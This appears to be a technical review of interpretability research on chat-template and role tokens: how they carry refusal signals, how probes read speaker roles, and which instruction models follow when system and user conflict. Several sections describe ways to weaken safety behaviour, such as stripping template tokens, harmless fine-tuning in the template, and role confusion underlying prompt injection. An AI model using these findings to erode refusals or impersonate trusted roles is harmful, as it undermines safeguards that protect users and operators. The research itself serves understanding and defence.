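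Many of these features were easy to interpret. Some responded to different reasons for refusing, and one responded when the user stated something false. Another responded to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation peaked at 57 for "When were you scared?" and at 16 for "When are people scared?"

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. That share is high, since these tokens make up a small part of most conversations, but it may partly reflect how the models were trained. The base model had probably seen few chat markers, so chat training had to give them a function almost from scratch, and new features would appear there whatever that function was. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places, so chat training may have made existing features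 active on template tokens instead of creating new ones.

### Patching only the template tokens

To test whether the changes at these tokens affect the output, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They ran both on the same conversation up to layer 13, in the middle of the network. The later layers of the chat model then continued from a mixture of hidden states:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} h_i^{\text{chat}} & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to the template} \\ h_i^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

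They compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_w p^{\text{hybrid}}(w)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{hybrid}}(w)}{p^{\text{chat}}(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the chat model and the hybrid assign the same probabilities. If the chat model gave one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the hybrid gave each 50%, the divergence would be 0.51 with natural logarithms.

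Across 512 conversations, the template patch left an average divergence of 0.239 over the full response and 0.507 over its second to tenth tokens. The model predicts the first token at the last position of the template, where the patch supplies the chat model's own state, so including that token would have made the patch seem more effective than it is.

For comparison, the researchers also started from the base model's states at every token and added features from the dictionary:

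| What the chat model's later layers receive | Reduction in divergence, first nine tokens |
|---|---|
| Base states, no patch | 0% |
| Base states and the less chat-specific half of 3,176 features | 6% |
| Base states and the more chat-specific half | 50% |
| Base states with every feature in its chat version | 78% |
| Chat states at template tokens, base states elsewhere | 50% or slightly more |

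The last row implies a divergence of about 1 without any patch. Over the full response, the unpatched divergence was less than a third of that, so 0.239 probably means the template patch removed at most about a third of the divergence. Replacing every feature removed 59%. The template therefore seems to matter most for how a response begins. Later, the model can also attend to what it has already written.

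The template patch and the feature patches are not evenly matched, because the template patch transfers complete hidden states at a few tokens, while the feature patches transfer parts of the states at all tokens. It would be fairer to compare the template patch with a patch of complete states at the same number of ordinary tokens, such as the last words of the request.

Even so, the result is hard to explain if template tokens only absorb spare attention. The hybrid has the base model's layer 13 states at the positions where it predicts these nine tokens, yet patching the template brings its predictions closer to the chat model's. But the template may only supply a signal, the same for every request, that this is a chat and the model should answer as an assistant. The patch would transfer that signal together with anything that depends on the request. Replacing the chat states with their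 average over many conversations would preserve the constant signal and show how much of the effect it explains.

### Refusal and the template region

Refusal is a useful test case because it depends on the request. A model that refuses usually does so from its first words, so it must have the relevant information by the end of the template. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed that this information comes mostly from the template tokens after the request, which they call the template region. They left out the tokens before the request, which can't contain information about it.

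The experiments used six chat models: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart with the same number of tokens, so that differences in length could not affect the results.

In most of the models, the last position of the prompt attended less to the request and more to the template region when the request was harmful. In Llama 3 8B, the request lost 5 percentage points of attention on average, and the template region gained 4.5. One head in layer 17 of this model attended mainly to the word "tea" in a harmless request and to the role token "assistant" in a harmful one.

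In Llama 2 7B, by contrast, attention to the request fell by 17.8 points, but attention to the template region rose by only 2.5, while attention to the BOS token rose by 15. Leong and colleagues connect this with attention sinks and suggest that these heads became inactive. So even in the same experiment, reduced attention to the request can mean that a model uses the template more or that many of its heads are inactive.

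The main experiment was a form of activation patching:

1. The researchers ran a model on a harmful request and on its harmless counterpart, and saved the value vectors from both runs.
2. They computed the last template token for the harmful request again, but replaced the value vectors in one region with those from the harmless run. The region was either the request or the template tokens before the last one.
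3. A probe on the last token's final hidden state gave a score for how likely the model was to comply. It distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%.

The researchers began with the heads that had the largest effect when they patched both regions, then added more. Patching only a few heads in the template region moved the score a long way toward the harmless request's score. Patching only a few in the request itself had little effect, and in most models the effect remained much smaller than for the template region as they added heads.

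The experiment compares two routes by which information about the harmful request can reach the last token, one directly from the request and one through the template region. Most of the information the probe detects comes through the template region. The template tokens had already attended to the request before the patch, so replacing the request's value vectors did not change the template tokens' states.

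Leong and colleagues also patched complete hidden states at single template positions, this time from the harmful run into the harmless one. The largest effects came from the middle layers, at positions before the last one. This is consistent with information collecting in the template tokens first and then moving to the last token.

The states of these tokens contain more than a refusal signal. When the researchers kept the harmless run's values in place while the model wrote its reply, one reply opened by announcing a simple math problem, although the request it was answering had nothing to do with math. They suspect the math came from the harmless request. This is only one example, but a refusal signal alone could not have produced it.

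In Llama 3 8B, a middle-layer probe trained at the end of the template also detected harmful content in the first 50 tokens of a reply. The model therefore represents harmfulness similarly at ordinary words, not only at template tokens. Leong and colleagues used this similarity to build a safeguard that monitors the reply and strengthens the harmfulness signal when needed. They don't claim that every chat model depends on its template to the same degree.

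### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

Harmful requests are mostly the ones that models refuse, so a probe that separates them from harmless requests could be detecting either harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in a model's hidden states can control refusal. Researchers usually estimate such a refusal direction from the difference between the average state for harmful requests and the average state for harmless ones, scaled to length one:

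$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

This calculation also mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pulled them apart by looking at the model's mistakes, which include harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template:

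| Request | Last token of the request resembles | Last token of the template resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | harmful requests | accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | harmless requests | refused requests |

At the end of the request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the template they grouped by what the model was about to do. A blog post also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* adds that, of the neighboring positions checked, only the last token of the request had states that grouped consistently by harmfulness.

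This can be reconciled with the patching results. Leong and colleagues trained their probe on harmful and harmless requests without separating out the model's mistakes, so the signal they found in the template region may mostly reflect the decision to refuse. On this reading, the model detects harm by the end of the request, then uses that information at the template tokens to determine whether to refuse.

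Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions have different functions by moving the model's hidden states along one or the other. When they moved the states of harmless requests along either direction, the model refused them. They then added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Moving the states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

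The researchers conclude that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. But "No" is also a common way to begin a refusal, so the direction may make words like "No" more likely, which would hide a change in judgment. In reply to a reader's question about the blog post, the researchers agreed that the direction probably works shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. A version of the test in which "No" meant harmful would be more convincing.

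Fine-tuning also provides evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. After fine-tuning made models accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal at the end of the request was largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026), a later training method, treats this separation as a weakness and links the two directions in both the prompt and the response to make refusal more reliable.

### Removing parts of the template

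Zhao and colleagues chose these two positions because they had noticed that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when all the tokens after the request are missing. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the effect of removing different parts of the template. They used HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with 320 harmful behaviors and five prompts for each. A separate model judged whether each reply complied. These are the compliance rates for three unmodified chat models:

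| Prompt format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.18% | 11.56% | 17.69% |
| No BOS or end-of-turn tokens | 16.38% | 15.69% | 32.44% |
| No role markers | 22.31% | 17.81% | 48.75% |
| Plain "Instruction" and "Response" labels | 35.44% | 17.75% | 33.94% |
| Request alone | 35.69% | 14.50% | 32.13% |

In Llama, removing the role markers did more harm than removing the BOS and end-of-turn tokens, and removing the whole template nearly tripled compliance. We would expect this pattern if several template tokens contribute to refusal.

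Gemma changed much less. Its rate with the request alone was only three points above its rate with the full template. With 1,600 prompts, each rate has a sampling error of about one point, or somewhat more because the prompts come in groups of five. Either Gemma's refusals depend less on its template or the removals affected its replies in some other way.

Qwen complied most often, 48.75% of the time, when only the role markers were removed, and less often when the whole template was removed. If the role markers mattered only because they carried information that refusal needs, removing the rest of the template too should not have lowered compliance. An incomplete template seems to disrupt this model more than no template does. Qwen doesn't use a BOS token, so the second row of the table can't mean quite the same thing for it as for the other two models.

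The last row is hard to interpret for all three models. The full templates for Llama and Qwen included a system message, and its absence from the request on its own may have affected refusal. Without an assistant header, a model may also continue the user's message, which the judge might count as non-compliant. In a smaller test on another benchmark, an intervention on a Llama model's hidden states made 9 of 40 replies repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted such replies as non-compliant. The 14.50% for Gemma could therefore include replies that were neither refusals nor useful answers. Checking how often each format gives a sensible reply to a harmless request would help to distinguish refusals from these other failures.

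Budathoki and colleagues also tested the plain labels on SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of unsafe requests. Replacing the chat template with these labels raised compliance by 8.4 percentage points in Llama, 3.9 in Gemma and 8.6 in Qwen. Compliance rose on both benchmarks, but by different amounts.

### Training with and without the template

The main experiment of Budathoki and colleagues was about distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They trained the three models on about 11,400 harmless instructions, either in the chat template or with the plain labels, and tested all of them in the chat template:

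| Model | HarmBench compliance before | Trained with plain labels | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

Training with the chat template weakened refusal more than training with plain labels did in every model, even though the data contained nothing harmful. It also changed the refusal direction more. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.53 to 0.75 with the chat template and 0.97 to 0.99 with plain labels.

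Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the models had linked refusal to the template tokens and that many harmless examples in the same format weakened this link. The results for Gemma and Qwen fit this explanation well, but Llama's fit it less well. Llama's compliance rate was 29.81% when both models' prompts used plain labels, but only 13.44% when the small model's prompts used the chat template and the larger model's used plain labels. The match between the two formats evidently matters too. Plain labels also taught the models less about following instructions, so part of their advantage may be that they changed the models less overall.

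### Unfamiliar formats

Removing template tokens also gives the model an unfamiliar format, which could weaken refusal regardless of what the missing tokens did. Qwen complied more often when the template was incomplete than when it was absent, which suggests that the unfamiliar format is at least part of the explanation.

The patching experiments avoid this problem because they leave every token in place. However, Leong and colleagues replaced the template's values with those from a harmless request. This removes information about the harmful request and adds misleading information that the request is harmless. Their results show that the last token uses information from the other template tokens, but not how often the model would still refuse if those tokens held no useful information.

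An experimenter could settle this by keeping the full template and replacing the hidden states of all its tokens except the last with their averages over many requests, half of them harmful. The last token would keep its own state because it produces the first word of the reply. The prompt's format would be normal, but the other template tokens would carry no information about the particular request. If Llama's compliance rate rose well above 12%, refusal would depend on the information those tokens had collected. If it stayed near 12%, the higher rates after removal would come from the unfamiliar format or from the loss of something the tokens add regardless of the request.

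### Other fixed tokens before the reply

Template tokens may also matter because of their position between the request and the reply. The filler dots in DeepSeek V3 held facts and intermediate results even though they were not part of any template, and a label such as "Answer:" can have a similar role in a prompt with solved examples.

Leong and colleagues found a hint of this in the smaller Gemma 2 model. They patched hidden states between runs on a harmful and a harmless request that both ended in a quotation mark. Patching at the quotation mark had a strong effect in the middle layers, much like patching at the template tokens after it. They suggest that punctuation at the end of a request acts as an extension of the template. This result comes from one pair of requests in one model, and the normal template still followed the quotation mark.

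Budathoki and colleagues used plain labels, with a fixed "Response" just before the reply, but this hardly helped compared with the request alone. Llama complied 35.44% of the time with the labels and 35.69% without them, while Gemma and Qwen complied somewhat more often with them. So a fixed label in the right position is not enough to restore refusal in a model that learned to refuse in its chat template. The label's hidden state might still carry information about harm that the model hasn't learned to act on, but only patching that state would show this.

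The decisive test would be to train two copies of the same base model on the same conversations, one with the normal chat template and the other with an arbitrary string of the same length between request and reply. Leong and colleagues' patching would then be repeated on both. If the arbitrary string influenced refusal as much as the template did, position and training would explain the result, and neither the special tokens nor the word "assistant" would add anything. A probe that reads the speaker's role from hidden states could not settle this, because a model might represent the role at these tokens without using it to decide whether to refuse.

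An easier version of this experiment works with existing models. An experimenter could insert a few neutral tokens at the end of every request, just before the end-of-turn token, and patch them separately from the template tokens. A strong effect would extend the quotation-mark result to many requests and models. A weak effect would be less informative, because a trained model may have learned to collect this information only at the tokens that always came before its replies.

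## Reading the speaker's role from hidden states

If a role token acts as a control signal, the model's hidden states must contain information about the speaker, and a probe should be able to find it. But in real conversations each role also has its own writing style, so a probe trained on those conversations could tell the roles apart by style alone.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives an example of how large this problem can be. Earlier researchers had used probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat-13B to infer four attributes of the user, such as age and level of education, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. A classifier that received only the user's words also scored 0.91 to 0.98.

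### Probes trained on neutral text

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoid this problem by giving every role the same text. For each model, they took 250 passages from web text and other pre-training data and placed each one in five roles: system, user, tool output, the assistant's reply, and the reasoning that some models write before they reply. They marked each role with everything the template requires, such as special tokens, role names and newlines. The probe's only input was the hidden states of the words between the markers, so it had to learn how the markers change those states.

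Some templates put the reply after a block of reasoning, so a probe could identify replies by their later position. The researchers therefore filled that block with random text and put matching filler before the text of the other roles.

At each layer, the probe turns a token's hidden state $h_t$ into a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

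The weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ come from training. Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it worked on new neutral text and identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

They then took a two-turn conversation in which GPT-OSS-20B gives advice on growing tomatoes. They ran it with the correct markers, with no markers, and with all of it inside one pair of user markers. The table shows the average probability that the probe in the middle layer gave to the role in which each text was originally written:

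| Original role of the text | Correct markers | No markers | Everything in user markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The model's reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text when it was placed inside user markers. Its style is distinctive, with clipped sentences and phrases such as "The user wants".

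A larger test used 200 conversations and four models. Here the researchers put user messages inside tool markers:

| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, user markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
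| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

If the markers alone determined these scores, the user score would fall to about zero inside tool markers. Ye and colleagues conclude that markers and style both contribute to a single internal feature for each role, and that style overrides the markers when the two conflict.

### Whether markers and style share one feature

In the tests, style moves hidden states along the probe's directions, usually further than the markers do. This doesn't prove that the model has only one feature for both style and markers, because the neutral training text never varied in style and the probe was therefore never trained to ignore it.

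For example, suppose a model stores "marked as reasoning" along the direction $(1, 0)$ and "sounds like reasoning" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Neutral text varies only along $(1, 0)$, so the probe learns that direction. Suppose also that a text inside user markers sounds strongly like reasoning and has the state $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. The probe outputs 3 for this text, but only 1 for a neutral text inside reasoning markers.

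A later layer could still distinguish the imitation from the properly marked text. If it projects onto $(0.8, -0.6)$, it gets 0 for the imitation and 0.8 for the marked text. The model would then have kept style and markers separate, and the probe could not have revealed it. Ye and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote that calls the two the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections". A better test would train a probe on every combination of style and marker to predict the marker alone.

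The percentages also make the markers look weaker than they are. In GPT-OSS-20B, changing the markers lowered the user score from 99.7% to 87.6%, or from odds of about 332:1 to about 7:1. The comparison is rough because these scores are averages over many tokens, but the markers clearly still had an effect.

Another test suggests that the probe detects more than the speaker's role. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at position 100. In GPT-OSS-20B, the unmarked text at the start scored nearly 100% as system text, while the marked system prompt scored about 5%. They take this as evidence that the model infers the system role from position. But the probe has to divide its probability among the roles even when a text has no marker, so its system score may partly measure how close a token is to the start.

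The results also depend on the model. In their own summary, Ye and colleagues say that all the models they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but fewer separated reasoning from the rest, and GPT-OSS-20B was especially good at it. The 85% scores come from GPT-OSS-20B, which suits the method unusually well.

In tests, prompt injection attacks, in which outside text gives a model unauthorized instructions, succeeded more often when the probe's score for a trusted role was higher. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a similar correlation in two newer models. The score may measure what the model acts on, or only something correlated with it.

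Mogford, who repeated part of the work on a single consumer graphics card, tested whether the probe's direction affects behavior by changing the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B. Pushing them along that direction changed the probe's score but hardly changed what the model did. A direction chosen specifically to change the model's behavior also had little effect, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Replacing the complete hidden states of a passage did change the behavior, but so did a random change of the same size. This experiment used only 16 prompts, so it could have missed a moderate effect. In a reply, a co-author of the original paper called the probe's directions "downstream measurements" of the role feature and not its cause.

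### Neutral text in the assistant's place

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of role markers when writing style gives no competing cue. They wrote 150 short, impersonal descriptions and placed each in an assistant, user or system message. None of the 25 open-weight models they tested had written these texts, so a text was the model's "own" only because the template assigned it to the assistant.

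For each layer, they measured the distances $D$ between the hidden states of the assistant (A), user (U) and system (S) versions of a text:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

A value well below one means the assistant version differs clearly from the other two. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index. They say a model has a self-index if, in some layer after the first third, the assistant version is the odd one out in at least 80% of new texts. Thirteen of the 25 models met this criterion.

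In Qwen3.8-27B, the input vectors for the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart, with a ratio of 0.98. After one layer, the ratio for the message text is 0.26, so the network itself sets the assistant's text apart. From the first third of a message to the last, the difference between the assistant and user versions kept 99% of its size, compared with 50% for the difference between the user and system versions and 39% for the effect of changing one ordinary word before the text. A control signal that applies to a whole message would need this kind of persistence.

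The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the assistant version than for either of the others, and all seven had a self-index. Six other models had a self-index but did not show this difference, and twelve had neither the self-index nor the difference.

If the two properties were unrelated, this pattern would have a probability of 0.004. That figure treats the models as independent, although several come from the same family. The threshold for recognition is also low. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B met it by answering "you" for 17% of assistant messages and at most 5% of the others.

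### Installing the assistant's coordinates

The strongest evidence in this study comes from editing the hidden states. At each layer, Li and colleagues found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. They then gave a user message the assistant's values along these directions and left everything else unchanged:

$$x' = x + BB^{\top}(y - x)$$

Here $x$ is a token's state in the user version, $y$ is the state of the same token in the assistant version, and the columns of $B$ are the eight directions. The edit was applied to the message, the template tokens that close it, and the question after it, but not to the role token.

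| Model | Answers "you", user message | Answers "you", assistant message | Share of the gap closed by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no written reasoning | 4% | 80% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0% | 97% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 9% | 41% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 5% | 24% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 38% | 9% |

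Eight random directions closed almost none of the gap. The reverse edit, which gave an assistant message the user's values, reduced the rate of "you" to 7% or less in every case. The models could still report the last number in the message and solve an unrelated multiplication, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

In the Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS models, the edits worked mainly at the template tokens that close the message. These tokens can attend to the role token and the whole message. They apparently store information from the role token about who wrote the message, and the model later uses it to answer the question.

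Li and colleagues also tested the edits in a number-guessing game in which the model is never asked who wrote a message. In one message, the writer says they have chosen the secret number. The model should wait for the user to guess if this is an assistant message, and should guess if it is a user message. With the assistant's values installed in the user message, GPT-OSS-20B acted as if it had chosen the number more often, by 56 and 72 percentage points under two versions of the rules. For Qwen3.8-27B, the increases were 5 and 25 points without written reasoning and zero with it. So some models use this information for more than naming the speaker, but Qwen3.8-27B must often work out its role in the game in some other way.

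### Models that mark their turns without added formatting

The three versions of a text sometimes differ in more than the role token, because many templates add formatting to the assistant's earlier messages, such as an empty reasoning block in Qwen3.8 or a tag for the final answer in GPT-OSS. Eleven of the 13 models with a self-index have templates that add such formatting, while most of the 12 without one have templates that add nothing.

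The two exceptions are phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, which distinguish the assistant's messages even though only the role name differs, so a role token can be enough to set them apart. The effect is strong in phi-4, where 35 of 40 layers meet the criterion on the message text, and weaker in Granite, where 17 of 64 do, none in the last third. Neither model recognized the assistant's messages as its own.

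Gemma-4-31B did so in a second version of the test, in which the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation. Its template adds no formatting either, so a role token can be enough for recognition too, at least when the message appears where it normally would.

Removing the extra formatting affected the models very differently. When the researchers hid the added tokens from all later positions in GPT-OSS, the rate of "you" answers fell only from 77% to 61% in the 20B model and from 97% to 94% in the 120B model. Without written reasoning, removing the empty reasoning block from Qwen3.8-27B lowered the rate from 79% to 10%. Only 9 of the 64 layers still set the message apart, all in the first fifth of the network, so by the study's criterion the model no longer had a self-index. With written reasoning, the model kept the index in most layers and answered "you" for 63%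 of the assistant's messages.

This weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion that newer training, perhaps on agent tasks, created the self-index in Qwen3.8-27B. The older Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture and no self-index, but their templates, unlike Qwen3.8-27B's, don't add an empty reasoning block. On the message text, 13 layers in Qwen3.5-27B and 6 in Qwen3.6-27B set the assistant version apart, similar to the 9 in Qwen3.8-27B without the block. Much of the difference between the generations may therefore come from the template.

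Li and colleagues argue that the installation test rules out an effect of formatting alone, because the edited user message has no formatting. But they took the installed values from assistant messages that were formatted. The edit shows that the model uses these values to identify who wrote a message, but not whether the role token or the formatting produced them.

### Predicting which instruction the model will follow

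Recognizing a speaker is different from giving that speaker's instructions priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicting system and user instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of cases. The researchers trained probes on its hidden states at the prompt's last token to predict which instruction it would follow.

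The best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for the two outcomes) of 97%. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the phrasing of the two messages and which instruction was in which message reached 80%. This baseline is probably too low, because it adds up separate effects for these features. It can't represent a model that writes prose rather than JSON regardless of which message contains which instruction, and that has different biases in other conflicts.

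The results for two other models, 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for GPT-OSS-20B, are weaker evidence of prediction because the best probes read tokens from the answer itself, the last token for Qwen and the first for GPT-OSS. By then, both models had already begun to answer in JSON or prose. Probes trained on one category of conflict also did little better than chance on others, so they had probably not found a general signal for whether the model follows the system's instruction or the user's.

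The role probes of Ye and colleagues address this question more directly, because they were trained on data without conflicts. In 160 conflicts, the ratio of the system score to the user score in GPT-OSS-20B predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUC of 0.74. This means that, given one random case where it followed the user and one where it followed the system, the ratio would rank them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting from the number of tokens gave an AUC of 0.59. The role readings are therefore modestly related to which instruction the model follows.

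### Accurate probes and effective edits

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction. The simplest takes the difference between the average states for the two outcomes, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. The most accurate also corrects for how much the states vary within each outcome, using their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

This correction gives more weight to components that vary little, even if the outcome changes them only slightly. Suppose the outcome changes one component by 2, with a variance of 4, and another by 0.2, with a variance of 0.01. If the two are uncorrelated, the correction gives them weights of 0.5 and 20. The resulting direction separates the outcomes well, but adding it to a hidden state barely changes the component that differs most between the outcomes.

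The steering results fit this explanation. In four kinds of conflict, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in 13.2% of its usable replies. Adding the most accurate direction raised this only to 15.6%, but adding the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. Even the averaged direction had no effect in two of the eight test conditions. In others, the model complied only superficially. For example, one reply avoided the forbidden past tense by switching to the future when the system message required the present.

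Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap across layers. Their prompts contained the same command either as a request to execute or as a note to summarize, with or without quotation marks. Probes distinguished the two uses with an AUC of about 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the link between quotation marks and use was reversed after training. This design controls for format better than an ordinary conversation allows. But all the prompts were user messages, and words such as "execute" and "summarize" marked the intended use, so the result concerns how a model should treat a text, not the effect of role tokens.

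The researchers then patched hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B between two requests, one that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. They replaced only the part of the hidden state along the direction that separates commands from notes. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although the distinction between commands and notes was already readable there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of choices, while replacing the rest of the hidden state changed only 4% to 7%.

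The large effect in the later layers is also a reason to doubt the direction's label. Both requests were genuine user instructions, so a direction that encoded only whether to obey a text should have had nearly the same value in both. By those layers, it evidently also encoded which tool to use. A direction can therefore be a good probe for a role, and intervening on it can strongly change behavior, even if the role information isn't what causes the change.

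## Changing role tokens while the text stays the same

Behavioral tests show whether a model acts on role information, which a probe can't show. The experimenter keeps a text fixed, changes the role markers around it, and checks whether the model's replies move toward what the new role calls for.

### A wrong claim in different roles

*The Self-Correction Illusion* tests whether a model objects to an error more readily when the error seems to come from someone else. The researchers put a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept 30 tasks per setting in which the model let it stand. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and name any mistakes. In some conditions, they first repeated the identical claim in a user message, in a calculator's output, or in a system message inside a tag with the word "memory". A judge model counted how often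 the reply explicitly rejected the claim:

| Model and task | Only in the model's reasoning | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in system "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, math | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |

Repetition alone explains little of this, at least in Qwen, where repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%.

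The researchers attribute most of the remaining gain to the role label, but one of their controls suggests it came from the word "memory". When they kept the system role and replaced "memory" with a nonsense word, Qwen rejected the claim in only 30.0% of tasks, compared with 33% to 40% for plain brackets or a meaningless tag without the system role. So the system role added nothing measurable by itself, and ordinary text inside the message made most of the difference.

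The user condition is a cleaner test of a role token because that message contained only the claim. Qwen rejected the claim 20 percentage points more often in that condition than when the model's reasoning repeated it, a difference of six tasks out of 30. The effect looks much larger in Llama, but the researchers did not run the repetition control on that model.

A chat template can make experimental results misleading, as with Gemma 3 12B. Its template has no system or tool role, so the software turned the system message into a user message and dropped the tool message. Gemma rejected the claim in 96.7% of tasks in both the user and "memory" conditions. In the tool condition it rejected the claim in only 30.0%, the same as without any repetition, because the repeated claim never reached the model.

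The role also affected the models' statements more than their calculations. Qwen's final answer was correct in 76.7% of tasks when the claim appeared only in its reasoning, and in 76.7% to 86.7% when another role repeated it. Llama's accuracy varied more, from 56.7% to 86.7%, but no difference from its 70.0% baseline was statistically significant.

### One message or two

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separate three things that usually change together when an instruction comes from a different source: its position, its role token and any words that name the source. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 tasks with conflicting instructions, and the researchers reviewed them. In one example, two instructions call for different tools to measure test coverage. The researchers collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open-weight models, testing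 the Qwen models with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 model settings. A program scored each reply, and the percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

One experiment set a line from the user against a line labeled as a saved note. Both lines came before the task. The researchers put everything into one user message, or gave each line and the task a user message of its own:

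| Model family | First line wins, one message | First line wins, separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72% to 90% | 25% to 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80% to 95% | 23% to 63% |
| gpt-oss | 75% to 76% | 53% |

Both layouts have the same words in the same order, under the same role. The only difference is that one separates the lines with a line break and the other with an end-of-turn token and a new user header. The template tokens lowered the first line's share by 20 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that template tokens affect how a model treats text, even when they don't change the speaker.

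This is probably because a model treats a later message as an update to an earlier one, but treats two lines in one message as a list. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast in tool tasks, because the program counted only the first tool call, so a model that ran both tools in the order listed would be scored as following the first line. The format tasks, in which a model must write its answer in one of several styles, don't have this problem.

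### The same policy as a system message and as labeled user text

Developers expect a system message to outrank a user message. To test whether it does, Laddha and colleagues sent a policy line followed by a conflicting line from the user, a tool or a saved note. They put the policy line in either the real system message or a user message, with the same label in both (for example, "Operator policy for this deployment."). For gpt-oss, they replaced the system message with the developer message, which has the same function in that format.

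In all 26 model settings, the policy won less often in the real system message than in the user message when the task required calling a tool or writing a file. The difference was 6 to 49 points in Qwen 3, 9 to 30 in Qwen 3.5 and 11 to 14 in gpt-oss.

These layouts differ in the policy's position as well as its role token. All three chat formats put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so a policy in the system role sits beside them, while the labeled user text comes after them. In the format tasks, which offered no tools, the system role did not reduce the policy's share in any of the 26 settings.

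This makes the tool definitions a plausible cause, but they can't be the whole explanation for gpt-oss. Tasks about the order of steps and about whether to carry out an action also came with tool definitions, yet in those tasks the developer role raised the policy's share in gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points.

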